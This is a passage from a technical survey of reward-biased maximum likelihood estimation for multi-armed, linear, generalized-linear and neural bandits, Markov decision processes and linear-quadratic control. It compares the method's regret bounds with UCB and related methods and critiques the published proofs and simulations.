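$$\bar r+\frac{\alpha}{2N}.$$

The estimate rises by $\alpha/N$ but the index only by half of that, because the other half pays for the loss of fit.

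The usual upper confidence bound (UCB) comes from the same quadratic. Instead of charging for the loss of fit, allow a fixed amount $w$ of it and look for the largest mean that satisfies

$$\frac{N(\theta-\bar r)^2}{2\sigma^2}\le w.$$

The constraint gives the index $\bar r+\sigma\sqrt{2w/N}$. With $\sigma=1$ and $w=\log t$, this becomes $\bar r+\sqrt{2\log t/N}$, which Auer and colleagues made standard in 2002. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with the constraint and like $1/N$ with the penalty.

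Suppose arm A has an average of 0.5 over 100 plays and arm B an average of 0.4 over 10, with $\alpha=5$ and $t=110$.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Plays | 100 | 10 |
| Bonus $\alpha/2N$ | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Reward-biased index | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Bonus $\sqrt{2\log t/N}$ | 0.307 | 0.970 |
| UCB index | 0.807 | 1.370 |

Both rules choose B. The reward-biased bonus is ten times as large for B as for A, while the UCB bonus is about three times as large. If B's average stays at 0.4 and $\alpha$ at 5, the reward-biased learner goes back to A after B has been played 20 times in total, while the UCB learner continues with B until B has been played 58 times.

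The difference can also be expressed as a loss of log-likelihood. The log-likelihood at an arm's biased estimate is $\alpha^2/2N$ below its maximum (with $\sigma=1$), which is 0.125 for A and 1.25 for B. UCB allows the same loss for every arm, $\log t$, or 4.7 here. The bias weight thus corresponds to a confidence set that allows a smaller loss for arms with more plays. For an arm played often, the set may be too narrow to contain the true mean.

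### The unknown gap

This narrowness matters for regret. Let $\Delta_a$ be the difference between the best mean and the mean of arm $a$, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two best arms. For Gaussian rewards, Liu and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha(t)=C\log t\qquad\text{with}\qquad C\ge\frac{256\,\sigma^2}{\Delta},$$

then the regret after $T$ plays is at most

$$\sum_{a\ \text{not best}}\left(2C\log T+\frac{2\pi^2}{3}\Delta_a\right).$$

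Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that logarithmic growth in regret is the best possible order. The same index and bound apply to any sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The proof starts from the fact that the average of $n$ plays lies within $\sqrt{8\sigma^2\log t/n}$ of the true mean, except with probability at most $2/t^4$. The danger is that the best arm has had bad luck and looks worse than it is. In that case its index falls short of its true mean by at most

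$$\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2\log t}{n}}-\frac{C\log t}{2n}.$$

For small $n$ the bonus outweighs the error, and for large $n$ the error is small. The shortfall is largest in between, at $4\sigma^2/C$, which is at most $\Delta/64$ under the condition on $C$. A worse arm that has had $2C\log T/\Delta_a$ plays has a bonus of at most $\Delta_a/4$ and an error of at most $\Delta_a/8$, so its index is clearly below that of the best arm. The learner plays it again only if some average falls outside its bounds, and the probabilities of these events sum to a constant.

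The number 256 is an artefact of the proof, but the dependence on $1/\Delta$ is real. A run of bad luck made the weight $3\ln t$ too small in the two-arm Markov chain, and the same calculation shows how large $C$ has to be here. Suppose that after $n=C\log T/2\Delta$ plays the average of the best of two arms is $2\Delta$ too low. Its bonus is then exactly $\Delta$, which lifts its index only to the other arm's mean, and the learner mostly plays the other arm. Such a run has probability of roughly $T^{-C\Delta/\sigma^2}$ and costs about $\Delta T$, so it contributes about

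$$\Delta\,T^{\,1-C\Delta/\sigma^2}$$

to expected regret. Unless $C$ is at least about $\sigma^2/\Delta$, this grows like a power of $T$. Whatever constant one picks, arms that are close enough together will defeat it.

UCB needs no such condition, because its bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error it covers. When $\sigma=1$, it plays a worse arm $a$ about $2\log T/\Delta_a^2$ times, which depends on that arm's gap but not on the other arms' gaps. The reward-biased bound for every worse arm grows as the smallest gap shrinks, because the bound depends on $C$.

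A learner who knew $\Delta$ would already know a good deal about the arms, so Liu and colleagues give a version that estimates it. At each step the learner computes upper and lower confidence bounds for every arm,

$$\bar r_a\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(K+2)\log t}{N_a}}.$$

If one arm's lower bound exceeds all the other arms' upper bounds, the excess is the estimated gap $\hat\Delta_t$, and otherwise $\hat\Delta_t=0$. She then uses

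$$\alpha(t)=\min\left\{\frac{256\,\sigma^2}{\hat\Delta_t},\ \beta(t)\right\}\log t,$$

where $\beta(t)$ is any function that increases without limit. Early on, $\beta(t)$ sets the weight. Once it has grown large enough for good exploration, the gap estimate takes over and stops the weight from growing faster than $\log t$. The regret is again logarithmic.

For plain bandits, the version of the method that attains logarithmic regret without knowing the gap computes confidence bounds for every arm at every step. Proponents nevertheless often present the method as a way to explore without such bounds. Hung and colleagues, for example, contrast its bias term with the concentration inequalities behind UCB. The learner could omit the bounds and use $\beta(t)\log t$ alone. The proof works as before once $\beta(t)$ has passed the required constant, and with $\beta(t)=\sqrt{\log t}$ the regret would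 grow like $(\log T)^{1.5}$ instead of $\log T$. This is only slightly worse asymptotically, but $\beta(t)$ can take a very long time to reach the constant. The adaptive theorem adds to the regret the time until $\beta(t)$ reaches $256\,\sigma^2(K+2)/\Delta$, which is about $e^{9.4\times10^{10}}$ steps with ten arms, $\sigma=1$, $\Delta=0.01$ and $\beta(t)=\sqrt{\log t}$.

### Simulations with ten arms

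In one simulation, Liu and colleagues ran ten arms with a gap of 0.01 for 100,000 steps and repeated each run 100 times. The Bernoulli arms had means from 0.61 to 0.70, and the Gaussian arms had means from 0.41 to 0.67 and unit variance. Besides UCB, the comparison included Thompson sampling, which draws a random model from the posterior distribution and plays the best arm in it, and information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected regret of a play against its expected information gain. For Gaussian arms, they ran only a variance-based version of information-directed sampling that needs less computation. They measured computing times in separate runs of 10,000 steps.

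| | Reward-biased | UCB | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli: mean regret | 263.5 | 1,809.5 | 426.9 | 406.3 |
| Bernoulli: median | 190.6 | 1,815.5 | 404.0 | 184.3 |
| Bernoulli: 95th percentile | 993.1 | 1,996.6 | 647.6 | 1,247.9 |
| Gaussian: mean regret | 730.6 | 1,412.2 | 932.7 | 775.0 |
| Gaussian: median | 263.1 | 1,395.9 | 876.0 | 544.1 |
| Gaussian: 95th percentile | 2,157.6 | 1,724.6 | 1,472.7 | 1,862.0 |
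| Milliseconds per decision, 10 Bernoulli arms | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 17.5 |
| Milliseconds per decision, 70 Bernoulli arms | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 666 |

The reward-biased rule had the lowest mean regret in the Gaussian problem above and in all seven other problems tested, including some with exponentially distributed rewards. Some of the leads are too small to mean much. In the Gaussian problem, the lead over information-directed sampling is 44, while the standard error of the reward-biased mean alone is 83. The difference in computation time is much clearer, since information-directed sampling took more than 100 times as long per decision with ten arms and almost 900 times as long with 70.

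The percentiles for the Gaussian arms suggest why the average regret is low. The best arm had a mean of 0.67 and the next two had 0.66 and 0.65, so a learner who spends the whole run on one of those two has a regret of 1,000 or 2,000. The 10th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the reward-biased regret are 135, 1,141 and 2,108, so at least a quarter of the runs seem to have settled permanently on a wrong arm. No method could have told these arms apart reliably in the time available, because each of two such arms must be played about 80,000 times before a gap of 0.01 amounts to two standard errors. Over a horizon this short, committing early to a good arm lowers the average regret, even though that arm is sometimes not the best one.

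The theorem doesn't explain these results because it requires the factor multiplying $\log t$ to be 25,600, and in the simulations, which used $\beta(t)=\sqrt{\log t}$, that factor never exceeded 3.4. The gap estimate played no part either, because even if one arm had received all 100,000 plays, its confidence bounds would still have been about 0.05 from its average, too far to detect a gap of 0.01. The simulations therefore effectively tested the simple index with $\alpha(t)=(\log t)^{1.5}$. With the theorem's weight, the regret bound would have been about 5.3 million, far above the maximum possible regret of 26,000 in the Gaussian problem.

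### Linear rewards

In many applications the arms change from step to step. For example, a news site chooses among today's articles, most of which it has never shown before. A contextual bandit describes each arm $a$ at time $t$ by a vector of features $x_{t,a}$, and in the linear version the arm's mean reward is $\theta^\top x_{t,a}$, with the same unknown $\theta$ for all arms. Feedback on one arm therefore also gives information about others with similar features.

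Hung and colleagues choose the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\ell(\theta)+\alpha(t)\max_a\theta^\top x_{t,a}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The optimal value here is the best mean reward available at the current step, since the options may differ at later steps. The last term keeps $\theta$ from growing large before there are enough data to determine it. The true reward distribution is usually unknown, so they substitute a Gaussian log-likelihood with unit variance, and their bound holds for any sub-Gaussian noise.

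The index follows as before, with matrices. Let $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^\top$, where $x_s$ is the feature vector of the arm played at step $s$, and let $\hat\theta_t$ be the regularized least squares estimate. Up to a constant, the objective for arm $a$ is

$$-\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top V_t(\theta-\hat\theta_t)+\alpha\,\theta^\top x_{t,a}.$$

It peaks at $\theta=\hat\theta_t+\alpha V_t^{-1}x_{t,a}$. Substituting this value and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the index of their algorithm, LinRBMLE:

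$$\hat\theta_t^\top x_{t,a}+\frac{\alpha(t)}{2}\,x_{t,a}^\top V_t^{-1}x_{t,a}.$$

The quantity $x^\top V_t^{-1}x$, often written $\|x\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$, is larger when the learner has less data about the direction $x$. If every arm has its own feature, it equals $1/(N_a+\lambda)$, and the index is essentially the Gaussian one. If the learner has instead played $(1,0)$ 100 times and $(0,1)$ ten times, with $\lambda=1$, a new arm with features $(0.6,0.8)$ has $x^\top V_t^{-1}x\approx0.062$, almost all of it from the second feature, which has less data. With $\alpha=\sqrt{110}$, the new arm's bonus is 0.32, even though the learner has never played it. LinUCB, the corresponding confidence-bound method, again uses the quadratic as a constraint, and its bonus is a multiple of $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ without the square.

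For the weight, Hung and colleagues take $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$, and they prove regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ with high probability. The gap between the arms doesn't appear in the condition or in the bound. To see why, let $e_t$ be the distance between $\hat\theta_t$ and the truth, measured with the matrix $V_t$. With high probability it is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log t}$ for $d$ features. As the learner plays the arm with the highest index, her loss at step $t$ is at most

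$$e_t\|x_t^*\|-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|x_t^*\|^2+e_t\|x_t\|+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|x_t\|^2,$$

where $x_t^*$ is the best arm, $x_t$ is the arm played, and the norms are those of $V_t^{-1}$. Whatever the value of $\|x_t^*\|$, the first two terms add up to at most $e_t^2/2\alpha$. This is the shortfall from the Gaussian proof again, and with $\alpha=\sqrt t$ it goes to zero on its own, without help from a gap. The other terms shrink as the learner accumulates data, because $\|x_t\|^2$ summed over $T$ steps is at most of order $d\log T$. A small weight makes $\sum_t e_t^2/2\alpha(t)$ large and a large weight does the same to the last term, and $\sqrt t$ balances the two.

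The unknown gap is no longer a problem because the goal is more modest. When features can change arbitrarily, some steps may offer arms with almost equal means, so a bound of order $\sqrt T$ that holds for any gap is a sensible target. LinUCB has a bound of the same order. For a fixed set of arms, however, the larger weight causes unnecessary plays of the worse arm. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the index with $\alpha=\sqrt t$ plays the worse arm about 5,000 times in a million plays and 50,000 times in a hundred million, compared with about 2,800 and 3,700 for UCB. The proof still needs a confidence bound to control $e_t$, but here the algorithm itself runs without one.

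Hung and colleagues simulated ten arms with three features each over 30,000 steps, with 50 repetitions and without tuning the weight. In one problem with fixed features, LinRBMLE had a mean regret of 186, compared with 541 for LinUCB, 1,343 for Thompson sampling and 1,220 for the variance-based form of information-directed sampling. A tuned method based on Gaussian processes did better, at 90, but it has no proven bound. LinUCB and information-directed sampling had median regrets of 15 and 45, far below LinRBMLE's 179. Their means are high because a few runs had very high regret. LinUCB's 95th-percentile regret was 3,047, compared with 275 for LinRBMLE.

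This is the opposite of the pattern for Gaussian arms, where the reward-biased rule had the low median and the long tail. The weights probably explain much of the difference. At step 30,000, $\sqrt t$ is 173 and $(\log t)^{1.5}$ is only 33, so LinRBMLE explores more in every run and seldom settles on a wrong arm. Whether the method is cautious or greedy depends more on the schedule for $\alpha$ than on the objective.

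### Binary outcomes and comparisons

A linear model fits poorly when the reward is a yes or a no, such as a click. A generalized linear bandit sets the mean reward to $\mu(\theta^\top x)$, where $\mu$ is a known increasing function. With the logistic function for $\mu$ and $z=\theta^\top x$, a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 contributes

$$r z-\log(1+e^z)$$

to the log-likelihood. That is $\log\sigma(z)$ after a success and $\log\sigma(-z)$ after a failure, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function and not the noise. The preference likelihood has exactly this form. If the reward of a response $y$ is $\theta^\top\phi(y)$ for some features $\phi$, then a comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is a logistic observation with $x=\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)$, and $r=1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$.

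The bias term carries over less directly. In the logistic bandit, the goal is to maximize successes, and the bias raises the log-odds of the arm most likely to succeed. If the arms were pairs of responses, the same bias would raise the log-odds of the most one-sided comparison. A developer training a language model wants good responses, not one-sided comparisons, so the preference methods need a different optimal value even though they share the likelihood.

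The generalized version, GLM-RBMLE, has no closed formula. For each arm the learner finds the biased estimate $\bar\theta_{t,a}$ numerically, by solving

$$\sum_{s<t}\big(r_s-\mu(x_s^\top\theta)\big)x_s-\lambda\theta+\alpha(t)\,x_{t,a}=0.$$

She then plays the arm with the highest

$$\ell(\bar\theta_{t,a})+\eta(t)\,\alpha(t)\,\bar\theta_{t,a}^\top x_{t,a}-\frac\lambda2\|\bar\theta_{t,a}\|^2.$$

The extra factor $\eta(t)$ (unrelated to the earlier parameter) grows slowly, for example as $1+\log t$. With it, the learner weights the bias more heavily when comparing arms than when fitting each estimate, which departs from the original objective. Hung and colleagues introduce the factor for the proof. In the linear case, the slope of $\mu$ is constant and a negative quadratic term cancels the error. When the slope varies, the cancellation works only if the bias has more weight in the comparison,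 and a growing factor eventually gives it enough.

With $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$ the regret is again of order $\sqrt T\log T$, if the slope of $\mu$ stays between two positive numbers $\kappa$ and $L$. The slope of the logistic function approaches zero at both ends, so the scores $\theta^\top x$ must stay in a bounded range. The constants in the bound depend heavily on that range. One of them contains the term $2(L/\kappa)^4$, which is about 5 if the scores stay between $-1$ and 1, and about 4 million if they run from $-5$ to 5. In a comparison, a score of 5 means that annotators prefer one response to the other more than 99% of the time.

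### Neural networks

*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* drops the assumption of linearity. The mean reward may be any function of the features with values between 0 and 1, and a neural network $f(x;\theta)$ approximates it. The objective for each arm keeps its form,

$$\ell(\theta)+\alpha(t)\,f(x_{t,a};\theta)-\frac{m\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of units per hidden layer and $\theta_0$ holds the network's random initial weights. As a function of $\theta$ it now has many local peaks, so nobody can find the exact maximum, and the algorithm comes in two approximate variants.

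At every step, NeuralRBMLE-GA runs gradient ascent on this objective once for each arm, then compares the arms using a slowly growing extra factor like the one in GLM-RBMLE. The likelihood can come from any of a broad class of exponential families and need not match the true reward distribution.

NeuralRBMLE-PC trains the network only once per step, without the bias, and obtains an estimate $\hat\theta_t$. It then corrects the parameters separately for each arm:

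$$\bar\theta_{t,a}=\hat\theta_t+\frac{\alpha(t)}{m}\,Z_{t-1}^{-1}\,g(x_{t,a}).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, and $Z$ is the counterpart of $V$, with gradients in place of features. The correction applies the linear formula $\hat\theta_t+\alpha V_t^{-1}x$ to a network. The learner plays the arm with the highest output $f(x_{t,a};\bar\theta_{t,a})$. In the linear case, this would mean comparing the raised estimates directly, which makes the bonus twice the one in the index. Changing $\alpha$ can offset this difference.

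The correction variant needs the inverse of $Z$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. One of the test networks had 378 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units, giving it about 38,000 parameters, so its $Z$ would have about 1.4 billion entries. The gradient ascent variant avoids the matrix but repeats the optimization for every arm.

Both variants have regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and an "effective dimension" that replaces the number of features. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. Training a wide enough network changes its parameters so little that the output is almost a linear function of them, so the linear argument applies with $g(x)$ as the features. The choice of $\alpha$ is more delicate than before, because it must be large enough for the learner to explore but small enough to keep the parameters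 near $\theta_0$, where the linear approximation holds. The theorems take $\alpha(t)$ of order $\sqrt t$ and assume that the learner knows the horizon $T$ and that no two feature vectors are parallel.

The bounds require very wide networks, with the number of units per layer at least of order $T^{16}$ for the gradient-ascent variant and $T^{21}$ for the other. The experiments ran for $T = 15{,}000$ steps, and $15{,}000^{16}$ is about $7\times10^{66}$, so the bounds do not apply to any network small enough to train. The paper acknowledges that its analysis needs very wide layers and reports that the method works well with small ones.

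The experiments used six real data sets (Adult, Covertype, Magic Telescope, Mushroom, Shuttle and MNIST) and ten random seeds. Researchers usually turn such classification data into a bandit problem by treating each class as an arm and giving a reward for choosing the correct one. NeuralRBMLE-GA had lower regret than most of the competing methods, which included neural versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, and NeuralRBMLE-PC was competitive with them. The regret of the reward-biased methods also varied less from seed to seed, as it had for LinRBMLE, but the evidence is weaker here because the linear simulations had 50 repetitions.

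The gradient-ascent variant did best with a Gaussian likelihood or a mixture of Gaussian and Bernoulli terms, though the pure Bernoulli version was still competitive. The MNIST experiments also varied the schedule, using $\alpha(t)=t^n$ with $n$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the results favoured the $\sqrt t$ schedule used in the theory. Of the five schedules, only those with $n=0.25$ and $n=0.5$ meet Kumar and Becker's conditions.

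## Markov decision processes and linear systems

In a bandit, the optimal value is the largest of the mean rewards. When actions also change the state, an action that earns little now may lead to states that earn a lot later, so the learner has to plan in order to find $J^\star(\theta)$. For a finite Markov decision process she solves

$$J^\star(\theta)+h(x)=\max_u\Big\{r(x,u)+\sum_y p_\theta(x,y,u)\,h(y)\Big\}\qquad\text{for every state } x,$$

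where $h(x)$ is the relative advantage of starting in $x$. Every candidate $\theta$ needs its own calculation of this kind.

The biased objective can also have several peaks, even in a tiny problem. (The example is our own.) A machine earns 1 on each day it works and nothing while it is broken. The learner knows that a repair finishes with probability 0.01 per day, but she doesn't know the daily chance of a breakdown, $q$. In the long run the machine works for a share $0.01/(0.01+q)$ of the time. If it has broken down once in two working days and $\alpha=6$, the objective is

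$$\log q+\log(1-q)+6\times\frac{0.01}{0.01+q}.$$

This has a peak of height $-1.26$ at $q\approx0.47$ and a higher one of $-1.19$ at $q\approx0.003$. Between them it falls to $-2.06$. The two peaks imply average rewards of 0.02 and 0.79, so they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to use the machine. A solver that starts from the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.5 and climbs will stop at the lower peak. Linear bandits don't have this problem, because the bias for each arm is linear in $\theta$ and the log-likelihood is concave.

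### An index for every policy

Mete and colleagues proved the first regret bound for the method in this setting. Their learner works in episodes, the $k$-th of which lasts $2^k$ steps, and she revises her estimate only at the start of each. Let $n(x,u)$ be the number of times she has taken action $u$ in state $x$, and $\hat p(x,u)$ the observed frequencies of the next states. Measured from its peak, the log-likelihood is minus the sum of $n(x,u)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p(x,u)\,\|\,\theta(x,u))$. Exchanging the two maximizations, as with the arms of a bandit, gives each policy $\pi$ an index:

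$$I(\pi)=\max_\theta\Big\{\alpha\,J(\pi,\theta)-\sum_{x,u}n(x,u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x,u)\,\|\,\theta(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

The learner follows the policy with the largest index. It can't find this policy by listing all of them, because even 20 states and 20 actions allow $20^{20}\approx10^{26}$ deterministic policies. The index is useful mainly in the proof.

The theorem gives a regret of order $\log T$ for rewards between 0 and 1, provided that every policy eventually reaches every state. With $|X|$ states and $|U|$ actions, the weight must be

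$$\alpha(t)=a\log\big(t^b|X|^2|U|\big),\qquad b>2,\qquad a>\frac{|X|^3|U|}{2\,p_{\min}\,\Delta_{\min}}.$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best. The learner must also know which transitions are impossible.

Both constants come from one step of the proof. With high probability, the true transition probabilities are within about $\sqrt{\log t/n(x,u)}$ of the observed frequencies. Putting the true model into the index of an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ then shows that

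$$\frac{I(\pi^\star)}{\alpha}\ \ge\ J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})-\frac{|X|^3|U|}{2\,a\,p_{\min}}.$$

The last term is the loss of fit. It contains $p_{\min}$ because a small error in the probability of a rare transition can change the log-likelihood a great deal. The condition on $a$ keeps this term below $\Delta_{\min}$. Once every state-action pair of a suboptimal policy has enough visits (some multiple of $\log T$), the policy's biased model is close to the truth, so the policy's index is lower than that of $\pi^\star$. The learner therefore follows a suboptimal policy only while at least one of its pairs has too few visits.

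As with bandits, the learner needs to know a gap that depends on the system she is trying to learn. Here the gap can be much smaller, because two policies may differ only in a state that they rarely visit. If the wrong action gives 0.1 less reward in a state that comes up once in a thousand steps, the gap is 0.0001. In their later overview, *The Reward Biased Method*, Mete and colleagues list as an open problem a worst-case regret bound that doesn't depend on the particular system. They also report that measuring fit by the $L_1$ distance from the maximum likelihood estimate, instead of by likelihood, would improve the constant in the bound.

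### Trouble with doubling episodes

The proof has a gap because it assumes that a pair with too few visits at the start of an episode still has few at the end, but each episode is about as long as all the earlier ones together. If the learner gives up a bad policy after 1,000 steps and the growing bias makes the learner try it again in episode 30, the learner then has to follow it for $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, which is roughly half of all the steps taken by the end of that episode.

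This is not a rare accident. In the two-arm example, the learner returns to arm B infinitely often. Logarithmic expected regret would require the probability of a suboptimal episode $k$ to fall at least as fast as a multiple of $k/2^k$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 there would be only finitely many such episodes. The theorem therefore fails for episodes of length $2^k$. (This argument is our own.)

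The paper's simulations already use the remedy, which is to end an episode when visits to some state-action pair during that episode exceed all earlier visits to the pair. The count for any pair can then only about double within an episode, and the rest of the proof still gives regret of order $\log T$, with different constants.

Mete and colleagues compared the reward-biased method with UCRL2, which follows the most optimistic model in a confidence set, and TSDE, a version of Thompson sampling. One of the three test problems was a randomly generated process with 20 states and 20 actions, and another had 50 of each. They generated the transitions for every state-action pair in advance so that all three algorithms were tested on the same random outcomes. The reward-biased method had the lowest regret on all three problems.

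The simulations used the weight $\alpha(t)=10\log t$. With 20 states and 20 actions, the theorem would require a weight of more than $160{,}000\log t$, even if $p_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\min}$ were both 1, their largest possible values. The good results therefore come from a weight at least 16,000 times smaller than the theorem requires. The bandit simulations also used a smaller weight than the theory covers.

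In the simulations in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, the learner may not have found the biased estimate. Mete and colleagues write that they computed it by extended value iteration, with no guarantee of reaching the global maximum, and they call efficient computation an important open problem. Extended value iteration suits UCRL2 better because UCRL2's confidence set gives each state-action pair its own range of transition probabilities, so the learner can treat the choice of probabilities as part of the action and plan as usual. A likelihood penalty can't be handled one pair at a time, because changing the probabilities for one pair worsens the fit by a fixed amount, but the gain in reward depends on how often the policy visits that pair, which depends on the probabilities for the other pairs.

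### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Control engineers more often work with continuous states, such as the speed and pitch of an aircraft. The standard model is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_{t+1},$$

with a cost of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$ at each step. The learner knows $Q$ and $R$ but not $\theta=(A,B)$, and $w$ is random noise. If she knew $\theta$, the best control would be a linear rule $u_t=K(\theta)x_t$, which a matrix equation (the Riccati equation) determines together with the optimal average cost $J^\star(\theta)$. Since $J^\star$ is now a cost, the bias favours low values. The cost-biased estimate minimizes

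$$V_t(\theta)+\alpha(t)\,J^\star(\theta),\qquad V_t(\theta)=\sum_{s<t}\|x_{s+1}-Ax_s-Bu_s\|^2.$$

For Gaussian noise with unit variance, $-V_t/2$ is the log-likelihood up to a constant, so the bias weight in the usual form is $\alpha(t)/2$.

A system with one state variable, with numbers we chose ourselves, shows why least squares alone can fail. Suppose the true system has $A=B=1$, with $Q=R=1$ and unit noise, so that the optimal average cost is 1.618. Suppose also that the learner estimates $A=0.77$ and $B=0.5$. The best rule for these estimates is $u=-0.461x$, and under it both the true and estimated systems follow $x_{t+1}=0.539\,x_t+w_{t+1}$. The predicted and actual average costs are both 1.709, so the learner is stuck in the same way as the one that plays only arm A. Every model with $A-0.461B=0.539$ fits the new data equally well. The bias moves the estimate along this line towards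 models with a lower optimal cost.

Kumar proved in 1983 that the cost-biased method attains the optimal average cost in such systems, and Campi and Kumar returned to the problem in 1998. Bittanti and Campi extended the approach to linear time-invariant systems in 2006 under the name "bet on the best". These results also establish stability, meaning that the average squared size of the state and the control stays finite. A poor control rule can make the state of an unstable system grow exponentially, so the cost of an error is unbounded, unlike in a bandit with bounded rewards.

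In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári replaced the penalty with a confidence set, in work that Mete and colleagues describe as motivated by this line of research. Their algorithm, OFULQ, picks the model with the lowest $J^\star$ among those close enough to the least squares estimate. They proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Both penalty and constraint

*Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Mete, Singh and Kumar, 2022) gives the first such bound for the cost-biased estimate, by keeping the confidence set as well. The estimate minimizes $V_t(\theta)+\alpha J^\star(\theta)$ over the models in the set, with $\alpha=\alpha_0\sqrt T$. With high probability, the regret is again of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that every candidate model is stable, by a uniform margin, under its own optimal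 rule.

The proof splits the regret into four parts. One consists of random fluctuations. Another comes from changing the rule, and it stays small because the learner changes the rule only a logarithmic number of times. A third measures how far the chosen model's predictions of the next state are from the truth. Bounding this part requires the confidence set, which keeps the chosen model close to the true one in the directions that matter for the observed states and controls. The bounds on the size of the state also depend on the confidence set.

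The penalty is needed only for the fourth part, the sum of $J^\star(\theta_t)-J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})$. Under OFULQ this is at most zero, because the true model is in the set and OFULQ picks the lowest cost there. The augmented estimate needn't be so optimistic. But since it minimizes the penalized objective,

$$\alpha\big[J^\star(\theta_t)-J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})\big]\ \le\ V_t(\theta_{\text{true}})-V_t(\theta_t)\ \le\ W_T,$$

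where $W_T$ is the squared radius of the confidence set at time $T$. Dividing by $\alpha_0\sqrt T$ and adding up $T$ steps gives at most $W_T\sqrt T/\alpha_0$. The penalty thus adds a term to the bound that OFULQ doesn't have. If the augmented method performs better in practice, the theorem doesn't explain why.

The reward-biased method performs much better in the simulations, which cover four systems with three or four state variables. The table gives the regret after 500 steps, averaged over 50 runs. Among the methods compared, input perturbation adds noise to the control, and the randomized method adds noise to the least squares estimate.

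| | Cost-biased | Augmented | OFULQ | Thompson sampling | Input perturbation | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable Laplacian system | 3,233 | 3,233 | $1.2\times10^6$ | $4.2\times10^{10}$ | 3,251 | 3,408 |
| System with large transients | 5,930 | 5,930 | $5.4\times10^{12}$ | $2.8\times10^{13}$ | 5,955 | 6,396 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 16,144 | 16,135 | $2.1\times10^{12}$ | $1.1\times10^{20}$ | 16,164 | 180,639 |
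| Boeing 747 | 540,297 | 528,805 | $4.9\times10^6$ | $8.2\times10^{11}$ | 540,248 | $2.2\times10^{14}$ |

OFULQ's enormous numbers probably come from temporary instability, as Mete and colleagues conjecture. OFULQ picked models on the edge of its confidence set, and a rule designed for such a model may fail to stabilize the real system. The cost-biased estimates usually lay well inside the set, so the versions with and without the constraint mostly made the same choices. A regret bound for the version without the constraint is still an open problem.

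These results are weaker evidence for the bias than they look. The simulations set $\alpha_0=0.01$, so with $T=500$ the weight was only 0.22. A model whose optimal cost is lower by 1 gains 0.22 in the objective, while the noise adds about 3 or 4 to $V_t$ at every step. Every run also began with 50 steps of random inputs around a rule already known to stabilize the system, so the learner had informative data before the bias took effect. The estimate must have been very close to plain least squares, and input perturbation, which uses least squares, came within 1% of the cost-biased method on all four systems. The comparison omitted plain certainty equivalence, which would have shown whether the bias helped at all. The table does show that strong optimism can be dangerous when the system is unstable.

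### Discounted rewards and shared features

When there are many states, estimating each transition probability separately takes too much data. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that every transition probability is a linear function of $d$ unknown parameters, $p_\theta(x,y,u)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y,u)$, with known features $\phi$. Future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. The bias is $\alpha(t)$ times the optimal discounted value from the current state, and the learner re-estimates $\theta$ at every step.

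With $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$, as in the linear bandit, they prove a regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T/(1-\gamma)^2$. Regret here is the value lost by following the current policy from each visited state onward, summed over the states visited. The weight doesn't depend on a gap, but the learner must still know the smallest non-zero transition probability, $p_{\min}$. The detailed bound has a term proportional to $1/p_{\min}^4$, which is 10,000 for $p_{\min}=0.1$ and 100 million for $p_{\min}=0.01$. If a state can lead to 15 others, $p_{\min}$ is at most 1/15, so $1/p_{\min}^4$ is at least 50,000.

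Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their objective isn't concave. Their theorem assumes an oracle that returns the exact maximizer, but in the experiments they approximate it using a gradient method with value iteration inside it. They compared their value-biased method with UCLK, a confidence-set method that solves a separate optimization for every state and action in each round of planning. Over 500 steps and 20 trials, the value-biased method had lower regret on every problem they tried, and its regret varied much less between trials.

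| Time per step | Value-biased | UCLK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 2 actions | 0.8 s | 3.1 s |
| 5 states, 4 actions | 2.4 s | 49.8 s |
| 15 states, 4 actions | 42.2 s | at least 35 hours |

RBMLE is much faster than UCLK, but at 42 seconds per decision it is still slow for a problem with 15 states, and a run of 500 steps takes almost six hours. In a Gaussian bandit, RBMLE needs one division and one addition per arm.

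## Maximize to Explore: the same objective for general function classes

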